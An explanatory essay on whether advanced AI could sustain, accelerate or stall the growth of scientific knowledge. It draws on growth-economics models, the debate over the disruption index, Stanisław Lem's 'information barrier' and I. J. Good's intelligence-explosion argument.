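# Whether advanced AI could sustain or stall the production of scientific knowledge

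## How scientific knowledge is produced and measured

Scientific knowledge grows because people do research, and the number of people doing it has grown enormously over the past century. Since the early 1960s, writers have debated how machine intelligence would affect the growth of knowledge. Two of the earliest, the Polish novelist and essayist Stanisław Lem and the British mathematician I. J. Good, reached different conclusions. Broadly, there are three possible outcomes. Science could accelerate, meaning that the growth rate of knowledge rises. Machines could sustain growth even as discoveries get harder or human researchers fewer. Or science could stall, with the growth rate falling towards zero.

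Each of these outcomes concerns how fast knowledge grows, and there is no agreed way to measure that. Economists have a simple formula that relates research effort to results, but they have fairly good data on effort and less reliable data on results. In August 2026, *Nature* published two teams' incompatible accounts of what had happened to science and technology since 1945.

### From a question to an accepted result

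Research starts when someone chooses a question. The researcher then forms a hypothesis, a possible answer specific enough to be wrong, and tests it with an experiment, a calculation or a proof. Other people check the result. Referees read the manuscript, rival groups repeat the experiment, and mathematicians go through the proof line by line. Finally, the field absorbs the result as its members teach it, use it and ask new questions because of it. Researchers often return to earlier steps, for example by choosing a different question after a failed test.

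In *AI in Science*, the economists Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) model the path from question to test as four stages: generating questions, generating ideas, generating designs, and testing. They treat each stage as a search through an enormous number of combinations, and they expect AI to help by predicting which combinations are worth examining. They multiply the productivity of the four stages to get the productivity of science as a whole, so doubling productivity at one stage doubles the total, while a stage with productivity close to zero keeps the total low. This constraint is milder than a strict bottleneck, in which only speeding up the slowest stage raises the total.

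AI systems now do some of the work at every step of research, though very unevenly. Researchers use language models to summarise literature, formulate hypotheses, design experiments, write and debug code, and draft papers, according to *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026). AI has gone furthest where ideas can be tested on a computer. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, lists recent examples. One is a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. Another is a set of several hundred mathematical manuscripts, many with formal proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. AI has also found faster algorithms for multiplying matrices.

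Progress is more uneven in biomedicine. AI agents propose new uses for existing drugs, and the proposals are compared in a kind of tournament. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's folded shape from its amino acid sequence, has become a standard design aid. But people still have to run the experiments and clinical trials, and Agrawal and colleagues identify those stages as the ones that could hold back output for a long time.

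The same division applies to checking. A computer can check a Lean proof, but checking a claim about cells or earthquakes takes people and instruments. Castellacci and colleagues cite a fully AI-generated manuscript whose review scores would have earned it a place at a 2025 machine learning workshop, though good review scores don't confirm a paper's results. Agrawal and colleagues adopt the working assumption that choosing questions and other acts of judgment will stay hard for AI for about ten years. Their argument for AI as an assistant to scientists rather than a replacement relies heavily on this assumption. Absorption is the least automated step, and people disagree about whether science needs humans who understand its results or only needs the results.

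### The idea production function

Growth economists compress this whole cycle into one line, the idea production function:

growth rate of A = θ S^λ A^(−β)

Here A is the stock of knowledge, S is the number of researchers (or, more loosely, research effort), and θ is a general efficiency term that covers tools, institutions and everything else. The model's behavior depends mostly on the two exponents.

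The exponent λ, usually between 0 and 1, accounts for duplicated work. When many researchers work in parallel, some pursue the same result and only one gets there first. Doubling the growth rate takes twice as many researchers if λ is 1 and four times as many if λ is 0.5.

The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, past discoveries do not affect the growth rate that a given number of researchers can achieve. If β is 1, every doubling of knowledge halves that rate. The economist Paul Romer's Nobel-winning model corresponds to λ = 1 and β = 0, so growth is proportional to the number of researchers. Ritter (2026) points out in *What Does It Mean for Science to Slow Down?* that postwar American data contradict this prediction, because the number of researchers multiplied without a similar rise in growth.

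With β above zero, steady growth requires more and more researchers. Suppose their number grows at a rate n. Then S^λ grows at λn. Meanwhile knowledge grows at some rate g, so A^(−β) shrinks at βg. The growth rate holds steady only if these cancel, which gives

g = λn/β

The result depends on the growth rate of the number of researchers, not on the number itself. Charles Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, states the same result for the economy, where long-run growth equals the degree of increasing returns (here λ/β) times the growth rate of research effort. He also argues that the United States has grown well above its long-run rate for more than fifty years because education rose, talent was better used, and a growing share of the world's people went into research. None of these improvements can continue forever; the share of people in research, for example, cannot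 exceed 100%.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that λ is 1, β is 2, and the number of researchers grows at 4 percent a year. Knowledge then grows at 2 percent a year. If the number of researchers stops growing and stays constant, knowledge growth falls to 1 percent after 25 years and to two thirds of a percent after 50, and it keeps falling but never reaches zero. If the number of researchers instead shrinks by 1 percent a year, knowledge approaches a ceiling at about 2.2 times its starting level. In this model, an end to recruitment is enough to cause a stall, even without a catastrophe or the discovery of a final theory.

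AI's effect on growth depends on where it enters the formula. If AI permanently doubles θ, as a very good instrument might, growth jumps to 4 percent and then slides back to 2, because the extra discoveries use up the easier ideas sooner. Science ends up with about 41 percent more knowledge than it would otherwise have had, growing at the old rate. If AI systems instead count as researchers, and their number keeps growing faster than the number of human researchers did, then n is higher and the gain in the growth rate lasts.

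Agrawal and colleagues use the Romer form, which has no β, so even a one-time improvement in scientific productivity raises growth permanently. They would call a rise in growth from 2 to 4 percent transformational. Whether such a rise would last depends mostly on β.

### Evidence that ideas are getting harder to find

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues (2020) made the best-known attempt to measure this. They treat growth as the effective number of researchers multiplied by research productivity, so research productivity is the growth rate divided by that number. Across a range of industries, products and firms, they find that research effort has risen substantially while research productivity has fallen sharply.

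The main example in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law, the regularity by which the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. That growth rate, roughly 35 percent a year, held for decades, but sustaining it came to take more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity here is the growth rate divided by the number of researchers. If the early workforce is counted as 1, productivity fell from 35 to 35/18, or a little under 2, a drop of about 94 percent. Over the roughly four decades compared, that is a decline of around 7 percent a year, which halves productivity every ten years.

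The number of researchers grew by about 7 percent a year and chip density by about 35 percent, which gives a β/λ of roughly 0.2 in the formula. This low ratio means that ideas in chip-making got harder to find quite slowly relative to the industry's progress, but the industry still needed an 18-fold expansion in research to keep its pace.

The numerator here is a percentage, which affects the result. A late doubling of chip density adds far more transistors than an early one, so counting transistors added per researcher would show productivity rising steeply. Bloom and colleagues reasonably use growth rates because theories of economic growth use them. The claim that research productivity is falling is therefore about sustaining exponential growth, and a field could make the same absolute advance every year with the same staff and still show a decline.

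Ritter's figures for the American economy as a whole show the same trend. Real GDP per person grew about 2.5 percent a year from 1948 to 1973, 2 percent from 1974 to 1999, and 1.4 percent since 2000, while the number of researchers has more than doubled since the early 1970s. Taken at face value, these figures imply that each researcher now accounts for less than a third of the growth that one did in the postwar decades. This is a crude estimate, since many things besides research affect GDP.

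Ritter also points out that Bloom and colleagues' calculation mainly shows that growth per researcher has fallen, not why, though their paper's title obscures this. Ideas may have become harder to find, funding agencies and universities may have got worse at their jobs (the explanation the White House science office appears to favour), or the problem may lie in the markets that turn discoveries into products. In the formula, harder-to-find ideas would show up as β and worse institutions as a falling θ, but the two are hard to separate using data on growth and headcounts. Research can still be a good investment when its productivity is falling. Ritter cites the Congressional Budget Office's estimate that a dollar of federal non-defence research adds $2 to $5 to GDP over three decades.

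### The burden of knowledge

One reason to suspect that at least part of the decline comes from β is that there is separate evidence for a mechanism behind it. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, Benjamin Jones (2008) starts from the fact that people are born knowing nothing and learn at a limited rate. As a field accumulates knowledge, each new generation has more to learn before it reaches the frontier. Researchers can respond by studying for longer, which leaves fewer years for discovery, or by specializing more narrowly, which makes them dependent on colleagues. Jones uses the microprocessor as an example. Ted Hoff had the idea and Stan Mazor helped develop it, but neither knew how to turn the architecture into a working chip, so they needed Federico Faggin.

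Jones tested the idea on 2.1 million American patents granted between 1975 and 1999. He found the ages of about 55,000 inventors by looking up their names and postcodes on a public birthday website. Among those who first patented between the ages of 25 and 35, the average age at first patent rose by 0.66 years per decade. The average team grew from 1.73 inventors to 2.33, and team size rose in all 36 technological categories. Inventors working alone became less likely to switch fields between patents, which he interprets as growing specialisation. Jones acknowledges that the inventors whose ages he found were not a random sample.

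Jones then compared fields at a single point in time, estimating the knowledge underlying each patent from the size of the tree of earlier patents behind it. In deeper fields, teams were larger and inventors more specialised. Age at first invention barely differed, even though inventors should start later if deeper fields demand more learning. Jones explains this by the way people choose their field. Nobody will study five extra years for the same expected income, so entrants spread across fields until income and training time are about the same in each, and inventors in deeper fields handle the extra knowledge by specialising more. Over time, though, the burden of knowledge rises in every field, and so does the age at first invention.

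In his model, the burden of knowledge affects growth in much the same way as running out of easy ideas would. It is therefore one possible source of β, and it is particularly relevant to machines because it comes from the limits of human learning rather than from a limited supply of discoveries. Castellacci and colleagues note that AI could in principle ease the burden by making existing knowledge easier to search and letting small teams do work that used to require large ones.

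### What papers, patents and citations count

The measures discussed so far count as knowledge whatever makes chips denser or economies richer. Counting papers or patents instead can support opposite conclusions about research productivity, depending on which is used. The information scientist Vincent Larivière calculated that the number of papers per researcher roughly doubled between 1996 and 2023 (Matthews, 2025, *Are groundbreaking science discoveries becoming harder to find?*, *Nature*). But older studies cited by Benjamin Jones found that patents per research worker had been falling across countries and across American manufacturing industries.

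Measures of scientific output disagree because they count different things. The number of papers can rise because researchers under pressure to publish split their work into smaller papers. Patents are legal claims that leave out most basic science, and their number varies with the habits of companies and patent offices. Citations record what later authors chose to mention, which reflects fashion as well as use. Total factor productivity, the part of economic output that labour and capital do not explain, is the most relevant of these measures to growth theory, but it excludes knowledge that never reaches a market.

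AI widens the gap between these measures. Castellacci and colleagues distinguish five ways of measuring research productivity and conclude that they do not rise and fall together. One study they cite, of 2.1 million preprints, found that output per researcher rose by 24 to 89 percent with the use of language models, depending on the field and the author's background. Measures of novelty and breakthroughs show no comparable increase. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan use the term "production-progress paradox" for growth in output without matching growth in progress. A surge in papers can occur whether scientific progress is accelerating, stalling, or somewhere in between.

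### The disruption index

Counting papers plainly will not do, so some researchers have tried to measure what a paper does to its field. The most prominent attempt is the consolidation-disruption index, or CD index. Curry and Waltman (2026), in *Disruption eruption*, give the intuition: if later papers cite a work but ignore the references in it, the work has broken with the past, and if they cite it alongside those references, it has consolidated what was already there. Let F be the number of later papers that cite only the work itself, B the number that cite both the work and something in its reference list, and R the number that cite only something in the list. Then

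CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

The score runs from −1 (fully consolidating) to +1 (fully disruptive). A paper with F = 6, B = 2 and R = 2 scores 0.4.

In a 2023 *Nature* study, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk applied the index to papers and patents from as far back as 1945. By 2010 the average score had fallen by around 90 percent, to near zero, across many disciplines. Newspapers and a number of policy documents presented this as a sign that science was running out of breakthroughs.

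The main criticism concerns works that list no references. For such a work B and R must both be zero, so a single citation gives it the maximum score of +1. *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2025) describes this problem and adds that bibliographic databases may contain many such entries simply because their records are faulty. In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, Holst and colleagues (2024) found nearly a million papers and more than 140,000 patents with the maximum score. A fault in plotting software had left these works out of the original study's charts, but its averages still included them. Missing references are more common in older records, so the early decades looked more disruptive than they were. When Holst and colleagues removed the works with the maximum score, the decline disappeared for papers and shrank substantially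 for patents.

*Nature* published a version of this critique in August 2026, about three years after the team submitted it. Vincent Ginis, a colleague of Vincent Holst at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB), said in a university statement that correcting the errors removes almost the entire decline. He added that this does not mean science is becoming more groundbreaking. The title of the *Nature* comment makes a weaker claim than the statement, that the artefacts "partially" drive the decline.

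Park, Leahey and Funk (2026) published a reply to the comment on the same day. They reran the analysis with the critics' own dataset, metric, exclusion rules and statistical model, and still found a decline. INSEAD, the business school where Park teaches, describes the decline as being as large as the gap between an average paper and one by a Nobel laureate. They also say that about one in five works in the critics' dataset is not research but an editorial, obituary, book review or children's book. These works cite nothing because they are not research, and the 2023 study had excluded them.

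An earlier version of the authors' answer, *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025), uses a regression to estimate the trend over time while holding constant whether a paper has any references. Having none adds about 0.69 to a paper's disruptiveness score, while the estimated drop between the start of the series and 1969 is about 0.013. A fall of two percentage points in the share of papers without references would therefore lower the raw average as much as the underlying trend did over those decades. The underlying decline is statistically significant by the late 1960s, but it is small compared with the possible distortion from papers without references. In a sample of millions, a decline can lose most of its size and remain significant, which partly explains why both teams can claim the evidence supports them.

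Even with the faulty records removed, the disruption score could fall because reference lists have grown longer over the decades. A longer list makes it more likely that a later paper will cite something on it, which lowers the score whether or not science has changed. Petersen and colleagues (2024) make this objection in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*. They also point to a re-analysis of patents that restored missing citations and found disruption rising in several areas of information technology. However, *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), an inventory of the literature, lists studies that used modified indices and still found a decline. One study of 463,000 physics papers from 1893 to 2010 used a measure designed to resist changes in the number of references and found a decline from about the 1960s.

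INSEAD counts more than 100 studies that support the authors' position, some of which use no citation data. These studies are some evidence, but those that share a family of indices can share its faults, so the count overstates the number of separate confirmations. Larrègue and Gingras (2026) reject the index altogether in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, an objection that no correction to the data could answer. In *Meta Morsels 3*, Curry (2026) passes on Larivière's advice to "run away from single numbers".

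Outsiders also cannot easily judge the dispute. The original study relied partly on Web of Science, a commercial database whose records the researchers were not allowed to share, so the critics had to use a different database, and each side now blames the other's data. Curry and Waltman do not say which side is right. Some decline in the index probably remains after the corrections, but the 90 percent figure is not reliable enough to use, and it is unclear what the remaining decline means for discovery.

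The Moore's law calculation uses only a growth rate and a count of researchers, so it does not depend on citations or the disruption index. However, it covers only one technology and does not explain why the work got harder. Chip density kept doubling for as long as it did because firms and laboratories kept adding researchers, at around 7 percent a year.

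## The case that science will run out of scientists unless machines take over

A workforce that grows by 7 percent a year doubles in about ten years. In the early 1960s Stanisław Lem believed that the scientific workforce as a whole was growing at that pace. In the fourth chapter of *Summa Technologiae* (1964), a long non-fiction book about the future of technology, he set out what he thought would happen when nobody was left to recruit. The title echoes Thomas Aquinas's *Summa Theologica*, and Lem's official website, Lem.pl, presents the book as an attempt at a secular counterpart. Lem said the book "sank without a trace", the science writer Lee Billings reports in Nautilus' *The Book No One Read* (2014), and English readers had no complete translation until 2013.

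Lem argued that science could keep growing exponentially only by recruiting ever more people, and that the supply would run out within a lifetime. He expected machines to determine what happened next. But he thought building artificial scientists to work beside human ones would only postpone the problem.

### Science as a channel of limited capacity

Lem treated science as the channel through which a civilisation learns about the world and itself. A single channel can carry only so much information, so engineers who need more capacity add channels in parallel. Science adds capacity by recruiting more scientists. But new scientists also produce new information and open new questions, which call for still more scientists, so each round of recruitment creates the need for a larger one.

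A loop like this produces exponential growth, which seldom lasts in nature. A bacterial colony that kept doubling would soon turn the Earth's entire mass into bacteria. Science had kept up its growth for three hundred years, and Lem knew of nothing else that had done so. By his figures, the number of journals doubled every 15 years, the number of scientists every 10, and the number of discoveries every 30. He expected growth to start slowing 30 to 70 years later, between about 1994 and 2034, when there would no longer be enough recruits to handle the information science generated. Lem called this the information barrier, or the megabyte bomb.

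Lem thought that theory would then go on growing, only more slowly, and that industry could draw for another century or so on theory it had not yet used. The first symptom would be the neglect of important discoveries. When Röntgen discovered X-rays, a considerable part of the world's physicists turned to studying them, whereas by the 1960s a discovery of the same importance drew a fraction of a percent. Lem compared scientists to a line of people advancing across ground that keeps widening, where the gaps between neighbours grow once newcomers stop joining.

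Billings, in Nautilus, describes the barrier as the point where human brains can no longer interpret the flood of information. Lem discusses the limits of the single brain later in the book, but in the fourth chapter he is concerned with the number of scientists. The two readings call for different remedies. Artificial researchers of ordinary ability would relieve a shortage of scientists, at least for a while, but even a million of them might not help if the problems are too hard for an individual mind.

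### Where the growth figures came from

Lem took his data from *Science Since Babylon* (1961) by Derek de Solla Price, a British physicist who became a historian of science. In *Quantitative Measures of the Development of Science* (1951), Price had already counted the entries in *Physics Abstracts* from 1900 onwards and the papers on determinants and matrices, a branch of algebra whose literature he traced back to the eighteenth century. The physics literature grew very nearly exponentially between the world wars. Price gives a doubling time of ten or eleven years for periods of exponential growth in both fields. A field growing that fast would need about sixteen years at its current rate of publication to match everything it has ever published.

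The algebra literature began with a single paper in 1760 and doubled every 11.8 years until about 1880, after which it grew by a roughly constant number of papers a year. Price thought an increasingly patchy bibliography might explain the change, but he preferred to think that the field's workforce had stopped expanding because recruits had followed the research front elsewhere. If output is proportional to the number of people working in a field, the literature grows exponentially while the field attracts newcomers in proportion to its activity, and linearly once its workforce stops expanding. He wondered whether the dominance of nuclear physics was likewise drawing recruits away from other parts of physics. Lem similarly complained that rocket ballistics and atomic physics held so many experts that other fields were suffering.

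Lem's barrier applies what happened to determinants to all of science. Price's data don't establish that extension, because a branch of algebra loses recruits to livelier fields, which can't happen to science as a whole. The extension rests instead on arithmetic about a finite population, which Price also did. According to a review of his *Little Science, Big Science* (1963) in The New York Review of Books, he calculated that another century of growth at the old rate would leave two scientists for every person alive.

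Price is better known for remarking that 80 to 90 percent of all the scientists who have ever lived are alive now, which *Little Science, Big Science ... and Beyond* describes as endlessly quoted. The remark follows from steady doubling. If the number of scientists doubles every 15 years and each scientist is around for 45 years, the number doubles three times in that span, and seven eighths of all scientists so far belong to it. The same would have been true in 1750, since according to Price (1965) the growth had been regular on a world scale for nearly 300 years, since the time of Newton. The remark would become false only if the growth slowed, as both men were predicting.

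The review also reports that science doubles every ten or fifteen years by most measures, but that the very good work doubles only every twenty. Lem described a wider gap, with scientists multiplying three times as fast as discoveries. He had noticed falling research productivity decades before economists had data on it.

### Why not simply drop the less useful research?

Lem thought that if a government short of scientists kept the important fields fully staffed and closed the rest, it might choose the wrong fields, whether scientists or politicians made the choice. He compared research to a lottery with a thousand winners among a million tickets. A group that buys every ticket collects every prize, but a group that buys only half of them may get no winners. Humanity had so far been buying all the tickets it could, because nobody knew in advance which research would prove useful. Penicillin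 and X-rays were discovered by accident, and pure research with no practical aim had led to most new technology.

His numbers do not support this. With a thousand winners scattered at random among a million tickets, the chance that a group holding half the tickets has no winner is less than one in 10^300. The group would almost certainly collect about 500 prizes, so halving research would eliminate about half the discoveries, a serious but predictable loss. The argument is much stronger if one ticket carries most of the money, because a group holding half the tickets would then miss it half the time. It is stronger still if discoveries depend on each other, as Lem believed they do. One discovery may first require a series of others in fields that nobody is working on any more, and he doubted that anyone could restrict physics without harming chemistry and medicine.

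The argument assumes that nobody can tell in advance which lines of research will lead to discoveries, and Agrawal and colleagues expect AI to help with that. Even a moderately good predictor would let a fixed number of scientists lose fewer discoveries for each field they abandoned. It would be least reliable for the discoveries Lem cared about most, because they resembled nothing before them.

### Win, draw or defeat

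Lem presented the information crisis as one round in a game between civilisation and nature, with three possible results.

Lem described defeat in the most detail. A civilisation that cannot get past the barrier stops studying everything and concentrates on a few directions, then on fewer still as these also run short of people. It might put its remaining scientists into energy, or give up astronomy as a luxury. Lem called the process speciation because civilisations would diverge as species do. He imagined some that could withstand disturbances of their star but not an epidemic, and others that knew nothing of their past because they had given up studying history. Every closure would make later ones harder to reverse. The state might have to restrict births or the choice of profession. Lem pictured rises and falls over hundreds of years rather than a sudden collapse.

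In a draw, a civilisation with enough energy for millions of years could withdraw into an artificial world built around itself, where it would regulate how much information arrives from outside and produce its own. Lem called this encystment. Astronomers elsewhere would see no sign of the civilisation, and he thought this was a likely reason why the sky looks empty. A draw would also stall the growth of knowledge about nature, though the inhabitants would have chosen this and may enjoy it.

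To win, a civilisation must be able to build channels of any capacity. Lem held that winning or drawing required cybernetics, then the young science of control and feedback in machines and organisms, and that defeat would come from neglecting or misusing it.

Lem was unimpressed by the idea of an army of artificial scientists, and his argument against it is brief. He called it a rather traditional solution because it continues the old strategy of adding researchers and leaves the structure of science unchanged. The number of synthetic researchers cannot grow forever either, so they would delay the crisis without overcoming it.

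### Amplifiers and information farms

Lem saw two ways to a real win. He took one from W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics, who had proposed an intelligence amplifier. A crane multiplies its operator's strength, often by about a hundred. A device that did the same for thought would raise an ordinary IQ of about 100 to 10,000. The difficulty is that the builder has to make something cleverer than himself, and any program he writes in advance limits what the machine can do.

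Ashby got round this by separating the production of ideas from the choice among them. A random process can produce anything. The binomial theorem takes only a dozen or so symbols in binary code, and Ashby calculated that the colliding molecules in a cubic centimetre of air produce that sequence several hundred thousand times a second, along with an immense quantity of nonsense. New theories are therefore easy to generate, and the valuable part of the machine is the filter. Lem accepted the principle but wanted to begin with less variety and more order, as a fertilised egg does.

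The egg led him to his own proposal, which he called information farming. To write out every chemical reaction that turns an egg into an adult animal would take quadrillions of formulas. Anyone who needs the animal can skip all of them and fertilise the egg. Lem asked whether a scientific theory could be grown in the same way, without passing through any brain, human or electronic. He sketched the procedure in some detail:

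1. Chemists make several trillion large molecules that change over time, choosing ones whose first changes run parallel to some process in the outside world.
2. The molecules pass through a series of "sieves". Each sieve has sensors on the real process and releases particles that encode its current state.
3. Molecules whose own state matches, because they have in effect predicted the process correctly, bind to these particles much as antibodies bind to their targets. They go on to the next sieve, and the rest drop out.
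4. The survivors model one particular process. Other batches, run at the same time, model related ones.
5. A second generation of molecules then has to predict the first generation while leaving some of its variables out. Those that leave out something essential go wrong and disappear. What remains at the end contains only what the whole class of processes has in common, which is what Lem meant by a theory.

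Farmers could then set theories against each other to breed more general ones. Lem admitted that he did not know what the molecules would consist of, and he compared himself to a master who teaches dragon-fighting to a pupil who cannot find a dragon. The farm would still need scholars to choose the initial variables and decide what was worth studying.

Brown (2026), in *Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop*, credits Lem with anticipating deep learning, the training of large artificial neural networks on data. Much of this is right. Lem expected capable machines to come from a process of selection that nobody had fully designed, and he singled out the perceptron, an early neural network, as promising. Modern networks do improve by having their predictions compared with data, and AlphaFold predicts the shape of a protein without anyone having written down the rule. But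 Lem wanted to use chemistry and preferred the chromosome to the brain as a model, while the technology that succeeded runs on digital computers and is loosely based on neurons. Much of what it learned also came from human writing. Research agents, the AI systems that read papers, write code and run tests, look far more like the army of artificial scientists that Lem had dismissed as traditional.

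### What happened to journals and scientists

Lem wrote that the world had about 100,000 scientific journals and would have a million in 2000 if growth continued. If the number doubled every 15 years, it would take 50 years to grow from 100,000 to a million, so his forecast works if the starting figure is for 1950. Starting from 1963, the total in 2000 would be about 550,000. The starting figure was probably also too high, because Price's curve showed all journals founded, including those that had since closed. Counts of active scholarly journals run to tens of thousands, far below either projection.

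Lem expected growth to slow before it reached the level he projected, so a shortfall is partly what he predicted. Price also knew such growth could not last, Pendlebury notes in *Science's Go-Go Growth*, even though his data showed the number of journals doubling every 10 to 15 years since the early eighteenth century. But Caroline Wagner and Dae Joong Kim, in work excerpted in Digital Scholarship's *The Price of Big Science*, find that the number of publications still appears to be growing exponentially, contrary to Price's prediction. Papers can multiply in a modest number of journals if those journals grow larger. Each researcher also writes more papers than before, so the number of papers is weak evidence about recruitment.

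Lem predicted that, at the current pace, everyone on Earth would be a scientist in about fifty years. A population that doubles every ten years grows 32-fold in that time, so about one person in thirty would already have had to be a scientist in 1964. The real share was far smaller. At that growth rate it would have taken closer to a century, as Price said. Fifty years later, researchers still made up well under 1 percent of the world's people.

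Growth in the number of American researchers fell below Lem's pace even though the country had not run out of recruits, which is a problem for his argument. By Ritter's figures, the number has somewhat more than doubled since the early 1970s, whereas Lem's pace would have multiplied it by about 32. Other countries, above all China, expanded faster, but the United States had the largest scientific establishment of Lem's day, and its growth slowed early, when nearly everyone still worked outside science. The likelier limits were money and research posts, and perhaps the number of people with the ability and the wish to do research. Lem did not predict a slowdown for these reasons, and a government could in principle reverse it by spending more.

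### A falling population

The current worry is that a shrinking population will produce too few scientists, whereas Lem imagined a crowded planet on which everyone was already a scientist. Charles Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, points out that standard growth models assume a constant or rising population, while women in high-income countries now have fewer than two children on average. Keeping a population constant requires slightly more than two. United Nations figures from 2019 put fertility at 1.8 in the United States, 1.7 in China, 1.4 in Japan and 1.3 in Italy and Spain. Because ideas cross borders, the relevant population is that of all the countries producing them, which may eventually mean the whole world.

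In the idea production function, a shrinking population makes S, the number of researchers, decline at some rate η. If knowledge is growing at a rate g today, then after t years

growth rate of A = g e^(−ληt) (A/A₀)^(−β)

where A₀ is present knowledge. The first factor after g falls because there are fewer researchers, and the second because ideas are harder to find. Multiplying both sides by (A/A₀)^β turns the left side into the yearly increase of (A/A₀)^β, divided by β. So (A/A₀)^β starts at 1 and rises at a speed of βg e^(−ληt), which dwindles to nothing. Added up over all future time, the rise comes to βg/(λη), and therefore

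final knowledge / present knowledge = (1 + βg/(λη))^(1/β)

If g = 2 percent, the decline is η = 0.5 percent a year, λ = 1 and β = 3, then the bracket is 1 + 12, and the cube root of 13 is about 2.35. Humanity's knowledge would level off at about 2.35 times what it is today. Half of the gain would arrive within about 74 years.

Knowledge reaches a ceiling because a workforce that shrinks by a fixed percentage each year can do only a finite amount of work. If it shrinks by 0.5 percent a year, all its future work will equal what today's workforce would do in 200 years. If the workforce instead stayed at its current size, knowledge would reach the same level after 200 years and then keep growing, more and more slowly but without limit. Slowing the decline to 0.25 percent a year raises the ceiling only to 2.9.

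Jones calls this the Empty Planet result, after a 2019 book by Darrell Bricker and John Ibbitson. In his example, productivity grows at 1 percent a year, population falls at 1 percent a year, and income per person levels off 60 to 90 percent above today's level. If ideas did not get harder to find, income would still level off, but at 170 percent above today's level. Jones takes β ≈ 3 from the case studies of Bloom and colleagues. Lem's figures, in which the number of scientists doubles every 10 years and the number of discoveries every 30, imply the same value. The agreement is partly luck, because Lem never explained how to count discoveries.

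When Jones lets families in his model choose how many children to have, he finds that a society may know which policies would bring back a growing population and still get stuck if it adopts them too late. Lem said something similar about abandoned fields of research, where early decisions become harder to reverse over time.

The philosopher William MacAskill devotes a chapter of *What We Owe the Future* (2022) to stagnation. He worries that a society could stagnate when it can already engineer deadly pathogens but cannot yet defend itself against them. Lem had made a similar argument about energy. A civilisation must learn how to use a new energy source while the old one lasts, and if coal and oil had run out at the end of the nineteenth century, he thought, nobody would have developed atomic technology in the mid-twentieth. In both arguments, a stall is worse than a pause because dangers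 and shortages keep accumulating. MacAskill also recognises that AI able to do research could prevent the stall.

None of this is certain. *The Great Filter hypothesis* (2026) starts from a peak of about 10.3 billion people in 2084 and lists several possible sequels. In one, population oscillates because life gets worse as numbers fall, people then give up less by having children, and births recover. The paper expects continued decline, however. The share of people who do research could also rise. If it rose from 0.1 to 10 percent, the number of researchers could keep growing at 6 percent a year for about 70 years while the population fell by 0.5 percent a year. On the other hand, the model assumes that knowledge is never lost. Jones mentions the economist Michael Kremer's observation that Tasmania's stock of technology shrank over thousands of years, though Kremer thought such losses had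 limited importance for the world as a whole.

### Whether artificial scientists only defer the crisis

The same model can be used to test Lem's verdict on the army of artificial scientists, again with λ = 1, β = 3 and initial growth of 2 percent a year. If machines as good as human researchers increased the scientific workforce 1,000 times overnight, and it then stayed at that size, the growth rate would jump a thousandfold and knowledge would almost quadruple within a year. Real science could not move so fast, since experiments take time. In the model, the growth rate then falls because, with a fixed workforce, it is inversely proportional to the cube of knowledge. After about 17 years, knowledge has risen tenfold and each researcher adds a thousandth as much to the growth rate as at the start, which cancels the effect of the larger workforce and returns growth to 2 percent. After another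 17 years, growth is down to 1 percent.

A larger army changes the timing very little:

| Researchers multiplied by | Knowledge when growth is back at 2 percent | Years until then |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 times today's | 15.0 |
| 1,000 | 10 times today's | 16.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 times today's | 16.7 |

The time never exceeds 1/(βg), here 16.7 years, because a bigger workforce uses up the easier ideas correspondingly faster. Jones's other pair of values, λ = 3/4 and β = 2, gives a limit of 25 years. Lem was therefore right about the growth rate, although this argument for it is better than his.

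But "deferral" understates the gain, because knowledge grows tenfold before the slowdown returns. Without machines or growth in their numbers, today's researchers would need more than 16,000 years to achieve that. Even steady growth of 2 percent a year would take 115 years. Civilisation also no longer faces the Empty Planet ceiling, provided that it replaces its machines as they wear out.

If the number of machines keeps rising, growth instead settles at the steady rate λn/β. With these values, a research workforce that grows 6 percent a year sustains knowledge growth of 2 percent, and one that doubles every two years sustains between 11 and 12 percent. Spreading the same thousandfold increase out at 6 percent a year would also prolong its effect, holding knowledge growth at 2 percent for 115 years.

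Lem objected, correctly, that the number of scientists cannot rise forever. But the same objection applies to the intelligence amplifier he preferred, because it would have to keep improving. In this model, an amplifier with an intelligence quotient of 10,000 that was built once and never improved would act like any other single jump in research effort, and its effect on growth would wear off on the same schedule. Lem did write of building ever greater amplifiers, which would sustain growth as well as a rising number of scientists would, for as long as either could continue.

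Information farming could escape this only if it lowered β, so that ideas stopped getting harder to find or did so more slowly. It might lower the part of β that comes from the burden of knowledge, since molecules don't need years of study. Lem gave no reason to expect the rest to go away. His sieves would still have to follow real processes in the outside world, so they could work no faster than those processes.

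## The case that machine researchers would make discovery accelerate

A one-time increase in the number of researchers speeds up discovery only temporarily, because the newcomers use up the easier ideas. The effect could last if the new researchers can also produce better researchers. I. J. Good argued in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) that machines would do this. The paper grew out of talks he gave in 1962 and 1963, before Lem's book appeared.

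### Good's argument

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". His argument takes up only a few sentences, but it relies on five premises, some of which he left unstated:

1. People can build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. A machine that far surpasses people at design could design a machine better than itself.
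4. Each new machine would be a better designer than the last, and the improvements would not shrink or take ever longer to make.
5. Better machines would make discoveries faster in every field, and not only in machine design.

Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would occur and leave human intelligence far behind. He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

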